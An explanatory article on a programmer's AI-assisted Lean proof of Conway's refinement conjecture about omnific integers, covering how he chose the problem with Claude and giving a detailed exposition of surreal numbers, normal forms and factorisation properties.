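# Dan Abramov's AI-assisted proof of Conway's refinement conjecture

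## How Dan Abramov obtained a proof with AI

On 18 September 2026 the programmer Dan Abramov described on his blog, Overreacted, how he had used AI to prove a conjecture that the mathematician John Horton Conway posed in 1976. Conway conjectured that whenever ab = cd for omnific integers a, b, c and d, there are omnific integers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh, so that both products have the same four factors. The omnific integers are the whole numbers of Conway's surreal number system, an ordered system that contains the real numbers together with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Abramov (2026) writes in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* that it took an entire month of free time and a "boatload" of tokens, the units of text by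 which AI companies meter the use of their models.

Abramov is best known for his work on React, a JavaScript library for building the interfaces of websites and apps. He calls himself a "noob" in mathematics. He wanted to find out whether a beginner could pick an open problem and have a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, solve it.

The statement Abramov proved is usually called Conway's refinement conjecture. "Conway's conjecture" alone is ambiguous because several conjectures bear his name, including two that are unrelated to Abramov's proof. Probably the most celebrated is the moonshine conjecture of 1979, in which Conway and Simon Norton predicted that the dimensions in which the monster group (an enormous collection of symmetries) operates match, almost exactly, the coefficients of the j-function, an object from number theory. Richard Borcherds proved it about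 a decade later, which helped him win a Fields Medal in 1998, according to Quanta Magazine (2020). Another concerns thrackles, drawings in which curves join points and any two curves either share an endpoint or cross exactly once. Conway guessed that a thrackle never has more curves than points, and he offered $1,000 for a solution, according to a reminiscence in Aaronson's *John Horton Conway (1937-2020)*.

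### Language models, tokens and Lean

A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. By 2026, frontier models could also work on a task for hours, reading files, running programs and revising their own drafts. Every token a model reads or writes takes computing time, so companies charge by the token, and the token count roughly measures how much computing went into a result.

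That cost varied widely in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 at its public rates, in an announcement reprinted in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That September, around 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of 'vibe mathing'* cites an estimate of about $1 million for the computing.

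Language models can write a faulty argument as fluently as a sound one, which is a serious weakness in mathematics, where one tiny error can invalidate a whole proof. People have the same trouble on a smaller scale, so mathematicians check and recheck their finished proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, takes over much of that checking.

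In most programming languages, the computer evaluates the expression 2 + 2 = 4 to the value "true". In Lean it stays a proposition, and whoever asserts it has to supply a proof, as Abramov explained in his 2025 post *Beyond Booleans*. Lean treats the proposition as a type, which in programming means a category of data such as "number" or "text", and it treats a proof as a value of that type. Lean then checks the proof by checking that the value has the type its writer declared, a kind of check that programming tools do routinely. This method also works for statements that no computer could settle by trying cases. There are infinitely many omnific integers, so nobody could test Conway's conjecture on all of them, but a proof about all of them is still a finite text.

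Abramov's project depended on the fact that someone who cannot follow a proof can still learn whether a computer accepts it. The verb in his title comes from "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, coined in February 2025 for programming in which the AI does the work and the person forgets that the code exists. Vibing a proof means using prompts to guide an AI to it without following the mathematics. TechCentral.ie points to one advantage over vibe coding, which is that Lean checks the proof, while vibe coding has no equivalent check. Abramov found the idea of solving a problem without understanding its substance "rather absurd", which made it more appealing to him.

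### A year with Lean and surreal numbers

The word "noob" needs some qualification, because Abramov had been interested in Lean and surreal numbers since the summer of 2025. His blog, Overreacted, is nevertheless mainly about programming. He lists its subjects as React, JavaScript, Lean and the AT Protocol, a standard for social networks, and long essays on React fill much of the archive.

On 11 July 2025, Abramov asked on the Lean community's chat forum how much of the theory of surreal numbers was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In the thread, *What's the current state of Surreal Numbers in Lean/Mathlib?*, he wrote that he had started reading about the numbers and could not tell whether Mathlib had a stub or a developed theory. Another member, Aaron Liu, pointed him to a separate repository on combinatorial games, the subject from which Conway's numbers grew. That evening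 Abramov posted a screenshot and asked whether Conway was essentially describing inductive types. A programmer builds the members of an inductive type step by step from earlier members, much as Conway builds each new surreal number from earlier ones. Liu had read it the same way, and added that Conway was taking quotients of such types, which means treating different constructions as equal when they yield the same number.

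Abramov published his first post about Lean, *The Math Is Haunted*, on 30 July and asked the same forum for corrections that day (*Blog post*). Two more posts followed within five weeks, according to the dates in his archive. The last, *A Lean Syntax Primer* (2025), is a guide for beginners in which he warned readers that he was still learning the language himself. So when he came to the conjecture, he had used Lean for about a year and done some reading on surreal numbers, but he was new to research mathematics. In his 2026 post, the words "math noob" link to his repository analysis-solutions, whose name suggests textbook exercises.

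News of how quickly AI models were improving prompted Abramov to begin. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models could solve problems at about contest level. Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, considers that estimate obsolete by May. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had stood for almost 90 years, was false. In a message quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he thanked a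 friend for asking about the conjecture and Anthropic's model Fable for working on it during the World Cup final.

Both results came from AI companies, and the public had no access to the model OpenAI used. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur mathematician, was in a position closer to Abramov's. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* lists his proof of Erdős problem 1196 among the year's breakthroughs with language models. By then "do a breakthrough" had become a meme on Twitter, and Abramov decided to try it.

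### Choosing the problem

Abramov himself chose the field of surreal numbers, which he finds beautiful because a single rule, repeated without end, generates every real number, every infinite ordinal and much else. He let Claude choose a problem within that field.

Abramov used three prompts to have Claude choose a problem. He first asked which unsolved problems about surreal numbers attracted it most, and why. Claude suggested several and noted that there had been recent progress on some of them. Abramov then told it to read up on whatever it wanted to know more about, to "follow your curiosity", and to consider older material as well. Finally, he asked it for one problem to work on, adding "be bold!"

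Claude's answer was the refinement conjecture. Claude's mathematical reason for choosing it was that the problem had recently become much narrower. Work published by L'Innocente and Mantova in 2024 had turned Conway's conjecture into an equivalent question about a certain kind of infinite series. Claude also said that this was the last of Conway's own conjectures about his numbers still open, and that 2026 was the fiftieth anniversary of *On Numbers and Games*, the book in which Conway set out the theory. Abramov did not know whether the claim about the last conjecture was true, and still did not when he wrote his post, where he asked readers to tell him either way. The anniversary persuaded him, for what he calls sentimental reasons.

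A mistake in the historical claim would have mattered little, because the proof is just as valuable if another of Conway's conjectures about surreal numbers is still open. Relying on the account of the 2024 reduction was riskier, because Abramov could not judge it. If the model had misdescribed that work, he could have spent his month on a question with no bearing on Conway's conjecture.

How much of the achievement lies in picking the problem is debatable. thezvi argues that getting a result often takes only asking the right question and letting the model work. The evidence is one of the results from OpenAI's ten problems, the existence of non-sofic groups, which two publicly available models also proved in their ordinary chat interfaces once people knew of it. However, those later users knew that the problem was within reach of a model and which way the answer went. Abramov knew neither,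 and had only a model's opinion that recent work might be enough to solve the problem.

### Could Lean express the conjecture?

Abramov's last question in that session before committing himself was whether the statement of the conjecture, without a proof, could be written reasonably concisely in Lean. He asked because without a concise statement he would have no way to convince anybody to look at a proof, even if he found one.

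His worry makes sense from the point of view of an expert who receives a long AI-written argument that supposedly settles a fifty-year-old problem, sent by a stranger with no record in mathematics. Reading it might take weeks, and the stranger cannot answer questions about it. A Lean proof reduces the work because the computer checks the argument and the expert has to read only the formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean with all the definitions it depends on. But a very long statement would cancel that saving, because someone would have to read many pages of definitions to make sure that "omnific integer" in the file means what Conway meant by it.

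Proving the wrong statement is a real risk. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, an August 2026 study of AI on open problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, took its Lean statements from earlier work, and according to the announcement, some of them may not faithfully capture the original conjectures. When a statement is wrong in this way, the computer can accept a valid proof that doesn't settle the conjecture.

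Claude answered that Lean could express the conjecture without much trouble. Abramov had written a Lean primer by then and could partly judge this himself. It seemed right to him, and he took on the project. In the version he published, the theorem is twelve lines long, not counting the definitions it uses.

### The first week

Abramov began by trying to one-shot the proof, which is programmers' slang for asking for the finished result in a single request. To prepare, he asked Claude which papers to give it and converted them from PDF to TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians write in. A PDF records where each symbol sits on the page, so a model has to work out the formulas from their layout each time it reads them. TeX stores formulas as ordinary text, so the model could read them without repeating that step.

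Then he told the model to solve the conjecture or find a counterexample, which the model had initially suggested. In one prompt he agreed that looking for a counterexample sounded good and added, "don't hesitate to burn all my tokens on this". By his account, these attempts failed "badly".

Looking for a counterexample was reasonable, since AI had disproved well-known conjectures that way over the summer. The Week reports that after the Jacobian result, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said finding a single counterexample is a different kind of achievement from a proof, because it involves searching through a great many polynomials, which is hard for people but not for machines.

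The refinement conjecture, however, was a poor target for that kind of search. Alpöge's counterexample was short enough to fit in one social media post, and other mathematicians could check it easily. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial function has an inverse if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's function has a constant determinant of −2, but it moves several input points to the same output point and so has no inverse, as Monash Lens explains. Both facts can be checked by calculation. A counterexample to Conway's conjecture would have begun with four omnific integers a, b, c and d for which ab = cd, which can also be checked by calculation. But its discoverer would also have had to show that no e, f, g and h fit them. There are infinitely many candidates to exclude, so the counterexample would itself have needed a proof, possibly a hard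 one.

Announcements concentrate on successes, so the headlines of that summer may make the plain request's failure to solve the problem seem more surprising than it is. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each. The OEIS study gives a better idea of the odds because it also counts failures. Its best model resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures, or 30 per cent, on a budget of $50 per attempt, and all the experiments together settled 160. Every conjecture already had a statement in Lean when the model started.

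Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, which dates from when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, describes the agent as surprisingly good at proving theorems in Lean. It could complete many complex proof steps independently, but it still needed a person as "project manager". Models improved a great deal afterwards, so the finding doesn't show what they could do by the summer of 2026, but it helps explain what was unusual about Abramov's position. He had long experience of software projects and could read Lean, but if the model took a mathematically hopeless approach, he had little chance of noticing it from the mathematics.

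### The proof

The project ended with a Lean proof of the conjecture, which Abramov published on GitHub under the name conway-refinement. He answers "yes, and no, and yes" to the question of whether one can produce such a proof with AI alone.

A version of the proof existed about two weeks before the post. Its entry in Palomar has an identifier containing the date 3 September 2026. Palomar is a registry of Lean-verified mathematics that Terence Tao announced in *Palomar*, on the blog What's new. The proof passed the registry's mechanical checks, and a few people familiar with both Lean and the field told Abramov that the formal statement seemed correct. He concluded that the result was likely to be sound, barring a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that checks proofs. He also invited readers to refute the result.

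## Surreal numbers and omnific integers

Abramov's post explains the surreal numbers with a single rule, which is to keep putting a new number in every gap between the numbers made so far. The spaces below and above all the existing numbers also count as gaps. Conway's own version also specifies how the new numbers add and multiply. He arrived at it through research on endgames in the board game Go, and he called its members simply "numbers". The word "surreal" comes from a short book that Donald Knuth published in 1974.

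### The finite days

Simons (2017), in *Meet the Surreal Numbers*, counts the rounds as days, beginning with day 0. No numbers exist yet, so the only gap is between nothing and nothing, and 0 fills it. On day 1 there are two gaps, below and above 0, and –1 and 1 fill them. These three numbers leave four gaps for day 2, which –2, –1/2, 1/2 and 2 fill. Day 3 adds eight more numbers: –3, –3/2, –3/4, –1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/2 and 3.

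Conway's arithmetic justifies these names. The gap rule alone gives no reason to call the number between 0 and 1 a half rather than a third. Conway writes a number as {L | R}, where L is a set of numbers below it and R is a set of numbers above it. The symbol means the simplest number between the two sets, which is the one from the earliest day. So {0 | 1} is the number that appeared between 0 and 1 on day 2, while {–1 | 1} is 0, because 0 is the oldest number between –1 and 1.

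To add x and y, Conway takes sums that have to be smaller than x + y and sums that have to be larger, and picks the simplest number in between:

x + y = {xᴸ + y, x + yᴸ | xᴿ + y, x + yᴿ}

Here xᴸ stands for any number in the left set of x, and xᴿ for any number in its right set. Let h be {0 | 1}. The formula gives h + h = {h | 1 + h}. The oldest number between h and 1 + h is 1, so h + h = 1 and h is 1/2. Multiplication has a longer formula of the same kind. With these formulas the surreal numbers obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic, and it is possible to divide by any of them except 0.

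The numbers also form a tree, with 0 at the root and two branches from every number, one to the left (smaller) and one to the right (larger). Each number has a unique path from 0. The path to 3/4, for example, goes right to 1, left to 1/2 and right again. Finite paths lead only to fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, so neither 1/3 nor √2 appears on any finite day.

### Day ω and the days after it

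The construction continues because the days are numbered by the ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and ω + 2, later 2ω, and much later ω².

By day ω there are infinitely many old numbers, and a gap is any way of splitting them into a lower part and an upper part. If every old number goes into the lower part, the new number is {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }, which is ω. If the old numbers below 1/3 go into the lower part and those above it into the upper part, the new number is 1/3. All the other missing real numbers are created on the same day in the same way.

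Another number, ε, fills the gap between 0 and the positive fractions. It is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and every other positive real number, so it is an infinitesimal. Simons identifies it by multiplying it by ω. The left set of the product consists of the numbers 2ⁿε, all infinitesimal, and the right set consists of the numbers 2ⁿε + ω/2ᵐ – 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, all infinite. The oldest number between the two sets is 1, so εω = 1 and ε = 1/ω.

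On day ω + 1, one new number appears between the finite numbers and ω, namely y = {0, 1, 2, … | ω}. The sum y + 1 is the oldest number greater than y and smaller than ω + 1, which is ω, so y is ω – 1. The usual arithmetic of ordinals has no ω – 1, because no ordinal comes immediately before ω.

The numbers ω – 2, ω – 3 and so on appear on the next days, and on day 2ω there is a gap below all of these and above every finite number. Let z be the number that fills it. Since z is smaller than ω – n for every finite n, z + n is smaller than ω. Since z is also greater than n, z + ω – n is greater than ω. The left set of z + z consists of the numbers z + n and the right set of the numbers z + ω – n, so ω lies between them, and no older number does. Hence z + z = ω, so z = ω/2. The same steps produce ω/4 on day 3ω and ω/8 on day 4ω. The square root of ω appears on day ω², in the gap below all these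 fractions of ω and above the finite numbers.

### The normal form

Paths are an awkward way to handle numbers of this kind, so mathematicians usually write them in Conway's normal form. *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* (2023) defines it as a sum of real multiples of powers of ω,

x = r₀ω^(y₀) + r₁ω^(y₁) + r₂ω^(y₂) + …,

in which the exponents y₀, y₁, y₂, … are surreal numbers and each is smaller than the one before. Every surreal number has exactly one such form. Abramov's example 75 + ω·3 + 1/ω becomes 3ω + 75 + ω^(–1), where 75 is the constant term because ω⁰ = 1.

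The sum may have infinitely many terms, and further terms may follow those. In ω + ω^(1/2) + ω^(1/3) + … + 1, for example, the final term comes after infinitely many others. But ω^(1/2) + ω^(2/3) + ω^(3/4) + … is not a normal form, since its exponents increase and it has no largest term. A higher power of ω is infinitely greater than any real multiple of a lower one, so the greater of two numbers can be found by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the coefficient of the difference's largest term.

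### Which surreal numbers are whole

An omnific integer is a surreal number whose normal form has no negative exponents and whose constant term is an ordinary integer, possibly 0. Weisstein's *Omnific Integer* defines the term this way.

The definition puts no condition on the coefficients of positive powers of ω, so ω/7 and √2·ω are omnific integers, though 1/7 and √2 are not. Positive exponents need not be whole either, so ω^(1/2) is also an omnific integer. Neither 1/2 nor ω + 1/2 is one, because the constant term 1/2 is not an integer. The constant term of ω + 1/ω is 0, which is allowed, but the number is not an omnific integer because it has a term with exponent –1.

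It may seem arbitrary to call a seventh of ω whole. An older definition makes the choice look more natural. According to Simons it came from Simon Norton, Conway's partner in the moonshine conjecture, and it counts x as an integer when

x = {x – 1 | x + 1}.

In words, x must be the oldest of all the numbers less than 1 away from it. The number 3 qualifies because it is the oldest number between 2 and 4. The number 1/2 does not, because 0 is older and lies between –1/2 and 3/2. Similarly, ω + 1/2 and ω + 1/ω do not qualify, because ω is older than both and less than 1 away from each. However, ω/2 does qualify, because every number older than ω/2 is infinitely far from it. Conway proved in *On Numbers and Games* that this definition is equivalent to the one by normal form.

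Sums, differences and products of omnific integers are omnific integers, so they form a ring, a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply. For products, this follows from the normal form. Exponents add when terms multiply, so no negative exponent can arise, and the constant term of the product is the product of the two constant terms.

### Where the path may turn

Abramov's rule for spotting omnific integers in the tree is that their paths only go left, only go right, or change direction only "after infinite steps". The rule works for his example, ω/2, whose path goes right through 1, 2, 3 and all the other finite integers to ω, then left through ω – 1, ω – 2 and so on without end.

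The path to ω + 1/2 also starts with infinitely many steps to the right, which lead to ω. It takes one more step to the right, to ω + 1, and then turns left. That turn comes after infinitely many steps in the same direction, so ω + 1/2 would count as an omnific integer under Abramov's wording, but it is not one. Requiring every stretch between turns to be infinitely long would not fix the rule, because the path to ω + 1/ω has ω + 1 steps to the right followed by ω steps to the left, and ω + 1/ω is not an omnific integer either.

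The steps of a path are numbered by ordinals, starting from 0. By a theorem in Simons, a surreal number is an omnific integer exactly when steps γ and γ + 1 of its path go in the same direction whenever the path has both. So the path can turn only at a limit position, which is a position such as ω, 2ω or ω² with no position immediately before it.

| Number | Path from 0 | Position of the turn | Omnific integer? |
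|---|---|---|---|
| ω/2 | ω steps right, ω left | ω | yes |
| ω – 4 | ω steps right, 4 left | ω | yes |
| ω^(1/2) | ω steps right, ω² left | ω | yes |
| 1/2 | 1 step right, 1 left | 1 | no |
| ω + 1/2 | ω + 1 steps right, 1 left | ω + 1 | no |
| ω + 1/ω | ω + 1 steps right, ω left | ω + 1 | no |

The path to ω/7 has infinitely many turns, but it passes the test too. By the formulas in *Surreal fields stable under exponential, logarithmic, derivative and anti-derivative functions* (2022), it is the path to 1/7 with every step repeated ω times. The path to 1/7 begins with one step right, three left, one right and two left, so the turns in the path to ω/7 come at ω, 4ω, 5ω, 7ω and so on, all of which are limit positions.

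The condition is necessary because a single step to the right never increases a number by more than 1. Suppose a path goes right from p to q and turns left on the next step. Every number it reaches afterwards lies between p and q, so it is less than 1 away from p. Since p is older than all these numbers, none of them is the oldest number within a distance of 1 from itself, so none is an omnific integer. The same argument with left and right swapped covers a left step followed by a right one.

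Omnific integers come in clusters. Each cluster has a centre with no constant term, such as 0, ω/2 or ω, and its other members are that centre plus or minus an ordinary integer. There are more centres between 0 and ω than any set can contain, so ω does not come just after the ordinary integers. Any two centres are infinitely far apart.

### Integer parts

Surreal numbers can be rounded down much as real numbers can. For each surreal number k, there is exactly one omnific integer z with z ≤ k < z + 1, called the integer part of k.

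The integer part z is the sum of the terms of k with positive exponents and the constant term rounded down to an ordinary integer. For ω/2 + 7/3 – 1/ω, this gives ω/2 + 2. The infinitesimal terms matter only when the constant term is already an integer and their sum is negative, in which case z is 1 lower. For example, the integer part of 1 – 1/ω is 0. The formula in *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* omits this correction and would give 1, which is greater than 1 – 1/ω.

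There is at most one candidate for z. The difference between two candidates would be an omnific integer with absolute value less than 1, and the only such integer is 0, since a positive omnific integer is either infinite or an ordinary positive integer.

Mathematicians also use "integer part" for a whole ring. A ring inside an ordered number system is an integer part of that system if every number in the system can be rounded down to a member of the ring in this way. Some systems have several integer parts. In *Factorisation Theorems for Generalised Power Series* (2017), L'Innocente and Mantova call the omnific integers the canonical integer part of the surreal numbers. They explain that in number systems built from series like the normal form, only one integer part is closed under truncation, meaning that cutting off the tail of any member leaves another member.

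Every surreal number is also a quotient of two omnific integers, because multiplying it by a large enough power of ω leaves only positive exponents. Even √2 is such a quotient, since √2 = (√2·ω)/ω.

### Shepherdson's theorem

√2 is a ratio of two omnific integers but not of two ordinary integers, so the omnific integers cannot share every property of the ordinary ones. In 1964 the logician John Shepherdson proved a theorem that helps explain which properties they share.

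The theorem concerns induction, the principle that if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number from 0 up. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for those numbers, allows induction for any statement in the language of arithmetic. A much weaker theory, open induction, allows it only for statements without "for every" or "there is", which are combinations of polynomial equations and inequalities.

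Kovalyov (2026), in *Some conservativity results for weak arithmetic theories in a language with exponentiation*, states Shepherdson's result that the non-negative members of an ordered ring with nothing between 0 and 1 satisfy open induction exactly when the ring is an integer part of a real closed field. A real closed field is an ordered number system with division in which, as in the real numbers, a polynomial that changes sign between two points has a root between them. The surreal numbers are real closed, so open induction holds for the non-negative omnific integers.

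One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a polynomial condition holds at 0 and passes from each n to n + 1, but fails at some positive omnific integer. In a real closed field, the points where such a condition fails form finitely many intervals and single points. Take the lowest of these that contains a positive omnific integer. Because every surreal number has an integer part, it contains a least positive omnific integer m. The condition holds at m − 1, since it doesn't fail at any omnific integer from 0 to m − 1. It must then hold at m too, which is a contradiction.

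Some familiar facts about ordinary integers remain true. Kovalyov gives the example that every non-negative x has a square root rounded down to a whole number, meaning a y with y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². Open induction proves this, so it holds for omnific integers. For x = ω + 1, y is ω^(1/2).

√2 is a ratio of two omnific integers, since x = √2·ω and y = ω satisfy x² = 2y². Raffer (2010) uses the same example in a related ring of series in *Diophantine Correct Open Induction*. One classical proof that √2 is irrational repeatedly halves a supposed solution in positive integers, which cannot go on forever. This argument fails for omnific integers because ω/2, ω/4, ω/8 and so on are all omnific integers. Fermat's Last Theorem also fails, since ω³ + ω³ = 2ω³ = (∛2·ω)³.

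Open induction cannot prove these facts, because it holds in a ring where they are false. *Analogues of Shepherdson's Theorem for a language with exponentiation* (Kovalyov, 2023) shows that neither the irrationality of √2 nor the cubic case of Fermat's theorem becomes provable when a power function is added to the language, with induction for quantifier-free statements about x^y. For Conway's conjecture, this means that the refinement property of the ordinary integers does not guarantee the same property for the omnific integers.

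### From ω to series in t

Most research on the conjecture uses a different notation, in which t stands for 1/ω. Then ω^y becomes t^(–y), and every exponent changes sign. The omnific integer 3ω² + ω^(1/2) + 5, for example, becomes 3t^(–2) + t^(–1/2) + 5. Omnific integers are now the series with no positive exponents and an ordinary integer as constant term. L'Innocente and Mantova write the whole ring as

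**Oz** = ℤ + ℝ((**No**^(<0))).

Here **No** stands for the surreal numbers and ℤ for the ordinary integers. The last part stands for all series with real coefficients and negative surreal exponents.

These are generalised power series. An ordinary power series has the exponents 0, 1, 2, 3, …. A generalised one may have any exponents from an ordered system, provided that its support is well-ordered. The support is the set of exponents with non-zero coefficients, and it is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has a least member. This is the earlier requirement of decreasing exponents with the signs reversed. The exponents –1, –1/2, –1/3, … meet it, but –1/2, –2/3, –3/4, … do not, because they have no least member.

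Without well-ordering, it might be impossible to multiply two series. The coefficient of t^z in a product is a sum with one term for each pair of exponents x and y that add up to z. If there were infinitely many such pairs, some infinite sequence of them would have increasing x and therefore decreasing y. A well-ordered support contains no infinite decreasing sequence, so each coefficient is a finite sum of real numbers.

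## The refinement property and other kinds of factorisation

For ordinary integers, the refinement property follows from prime factorisation. Abramov illustrates it with 10 × 21 = 6 × 35. The four numbers factor into primes as 2 × 5, 3 × 7, 2 × 3 and 5 × 7, so both products contain the same four primes, grouped differently. In the conjecture's notation, a = 10, b = 21, c = 6 and d = 35, and the pieces are e = 2, f = 5, g = 3 and h = 7. In a grid with e and f in the top row and g and h in the bottom row, the rows multiply to a and b and the columns to c and d.

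| | c = 6 | d = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **a = 10** | e = 2 | f = 5 |
| **b = 21** | g = 3 | h = 7 |

The pieces do not have to be primes. For 12 × 10 = 8 × 15, the grid can have 4 and 3 in its top row and 2 and 5 in its bottom row, even though 4 is not prime. So the property makes sense even in a ring whose elements do not break down into primes at all.

The refinement property also extends to longer products. *Factorisation of germ-like series* (L'Innocente and Mantova, 2017) defines a refinement of a factorisation as one that replaces each factor with a product of smaller ones, apart from constants. If any two equal products of two factors have a common refinement, then so do any two equal finite products, because one can split off a single factor at a time and apply the two-factor case to what remains. For example, the common refinement of a product of three factors and a product of four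 forms a grid with three rows and four columns.

### Irreducible and prime numbers

The following definitions apply to any ring in which the order of multiplication does not matter and the product of two non-zero members is never 0. In such a ring, x divides y if y = xz for some z in the ring. For example, 2 divides ω in the omnific integers because ω/2 is also an omnific integer.

A unit is a member that divides 1. The ordinary integers and the omnific integers have the same units, 1 and –1. If xy = 1 for two omnific integers, their largest exponents add up to 0. Neither exponent is negative, so both are 0, which makes x and y ordinary integers.

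School definitions of a prime number usually describe what algebraists call an irreducible, which is a nonzero non-unit that is not a product of two non-units. A prime is a nonzero non-unit that divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. Every prime p is irreducible, because if p = xy, then p divides x or y, say x = pz. Then p = pzy, so zy = 1 and y is a unit.

An irreducible need not be prime, however. The standard example is the ring of numbers a + b√–5, where a and b are ordinary integers. In this ring 6 has two factorisations:

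2 × 3 = (1 + √–5)(1 – √–5)

The norm of a number a + b√–5 is a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and only the units 1 and –1 have norm 1. The four factors above have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6. A proper factor of any of them would need norm 2 or 3, but a² + 5b² never equals 2 or 3, so all four are irreducible. Yet 2 is not prime, because it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor.

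Refinement fails here as well. The grid would require 2 = ef, where e divides 1 + √–5 and f divides 1 – √–5. The norm of e must then divide both 4 and 6, so it is 1 or 2, and no number in the ring has norm 2. So e is a unit, and by the same argument so is f. Then 2 would also be a unit, which it is not.

### From unique factorisation to refinement

Unique factorisation means that every member except 0 and the units is a product of finitely many irreducibles, and there is only one such product apart from the order of the factors and multiplication by units. A GCD domain is a ring in which any two members have a greatest common divisor, meaning a common divisor that all the other common divisors divide.

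Every unique factorisation domain is a GCD domain, because multiplying the irreducible factors that two non-zero elements share gives a greatest common divisor.

Every GCD domain has the refinement property. Given ab = cd with all four factors nonzero, let e be a greatest common divisor of a and c, and write a = ef and c = eg. Cancelling e from ab = cd gives fb = gd, so f divides gd. It also divides fd, so it divides the greatest common divisor of fd and gd, which is d because f and g have no common divisors except units. Writing d = fh and cancelling f from fb = gd then gives b = gh. For 10 × 21 = 6 × 35, this gives e = 2, f = 5, g = 3 and h = 7.

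Mathematicians often state the refinement property in terms of divisors: if a divides cd, then a = ef for some e that divides c and some f that divides d. L'Innocente and Mantova note that this is equivalent to the four-piece form. To derive the divisor form from the four-piece form, suppose a divides cd. Then ab = cd for some b, and the four-piece form gives a = ef, c = eg and d = fh, so e divides c and f divides d.

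In the other direction, suppose ab = cd and a is not 0. Since a divides cd, the divisor form gives a = ef with c = eg and d = fh. Substituting these into ab = cd gives efb = efgh, and cancelling ef leaves b = gh. If a = 0, then c or d is also 0. If c = 0, we can take e = 0, f = d, g = b and h = 1. If d = 0, we can take e = c, f = 0, g = 1 and h = b. Research papers usually call a ring with this property a pre-Schreier domain.

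The divisor form of refinement implies that every irreducible is prime. Suppose an irreducible p divides cd. Then p = ef, where e divides c and f divides d. Because p is irreducible, e or f is a unit. If f is a unit, p differs from e only by a unit, so p divides c. Likewise, if e is a unit, p divides d.

The four properties therefore form a chain:

unique factorisation → GCD domain → refinement → every irreducible is prime

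None of these arrows can be reversed in general. For example, finite sums of real multiples of ω^q, where each q is a non-negative fraction, form a GCD domain. Any two of these sums are polynomials in the same root of ω, so Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor. But this ring does not have unique factorisation, because ω is the square of ω^(1/2), which is the square of ω^(1/4), and so on.

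The last arrow fails to reverse for the ordinary polynomials in ω with real coefficients and an integer as constant term. The irreducibles in this ring are the ordinary primes, with either sign, and the non-constant polynomials with constant term 1 or –1 that do not factor over the real numbers. All of these are prime. But the equation

ω·ω = (√2·ω)(ω/√2)

has no refinement there. One of the two pieces of the first ω would have to be an ordinary integer n, because the ring contains no fractional powers of ω. If e = n, then g = √2·ω/n and h = n/√2. If f = n, then e = ω/n and g = √2·n. Each case requires a constant that is not an integer.

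The same equation does have a refinement in the omnific integers, which include ω^(1/2). The first ω can be split into the factors ω^(1/2) and ω^(1/2), and the second into √2·ω^(1/2) and ω^(1/2)/√2. This refinement is possible because ω has infinitely many smaller roots, which also make unique factorisation impossible.

### Factorising omnific integers

In L'Innocente and Mantova (2024), in *A factorisation theory for generalised power series and omnific integers*, the first example of endless factorisation is ω itself:

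ω = 2·(ω/2) = 3·(ω/3) = ω^(1/2)·ω^(1/2) = ω^(1/3)·ω^(1/3)·ω^(1/3) = …

No finite factorisation of ω consists entirely of irreducibles. The constant term of a product of omnific integers is the product of their constant terms, and ω has constant term 0, so at least one factor has constant term 0. That factor is infinite, and half of it is still an omnific integer, so it is the product of 2 and its half, neither of which is a unit. The same reasoning applies to every non-zero omnific integer with constant term 0.

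A non-zero constant term does not prevent endless splitting either. The 2024 paper also gives

ω² – 1 = (ω + 1)(ω – 1) = (ω + 1)(ω^(1/2) + 1)(ω^(1/2) – 1) = …

The factor ω + 1 splits too, into ω^(1/3) + 1 and ω^(2/3) − ω^(1/3) + 1. No infinite omnific integer that is a finite sum of rational powers of ω, with real coefficients, is irreducible. Such a number is a polynomial in ω^(1/n) for some n, and writing it in terms of ω^(1/(3n)) triples its degree. Every real polynomial of degree 3 or more is a product of real polynomials of lower degree. If the constant term is not 0, we can rescale the two factors so that their constant terms are 1 and the original integer.

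Powers of ω can even have divisors that are not powers. The paper's example is

ω^ω = (ω + 1)(ω^(ω–1) – ω^(ω–2) + ω^(ω–3) – …)

The second factor is an omnific integer because its exponents, ω – 1, ω – 2, ω – 3 and so on, are all positive. Dividing ω by ω + 1 gives 1 – 1/ω + …, which is not an omnific integer. But ω^(1/ω) + 1 does divide ω, since the exponents in the quotient, 1 – 1/ω, 1 – 2/ω and so on, are all positive. A proof of refinement has to deal with all such divisors, which would be easy to miss.

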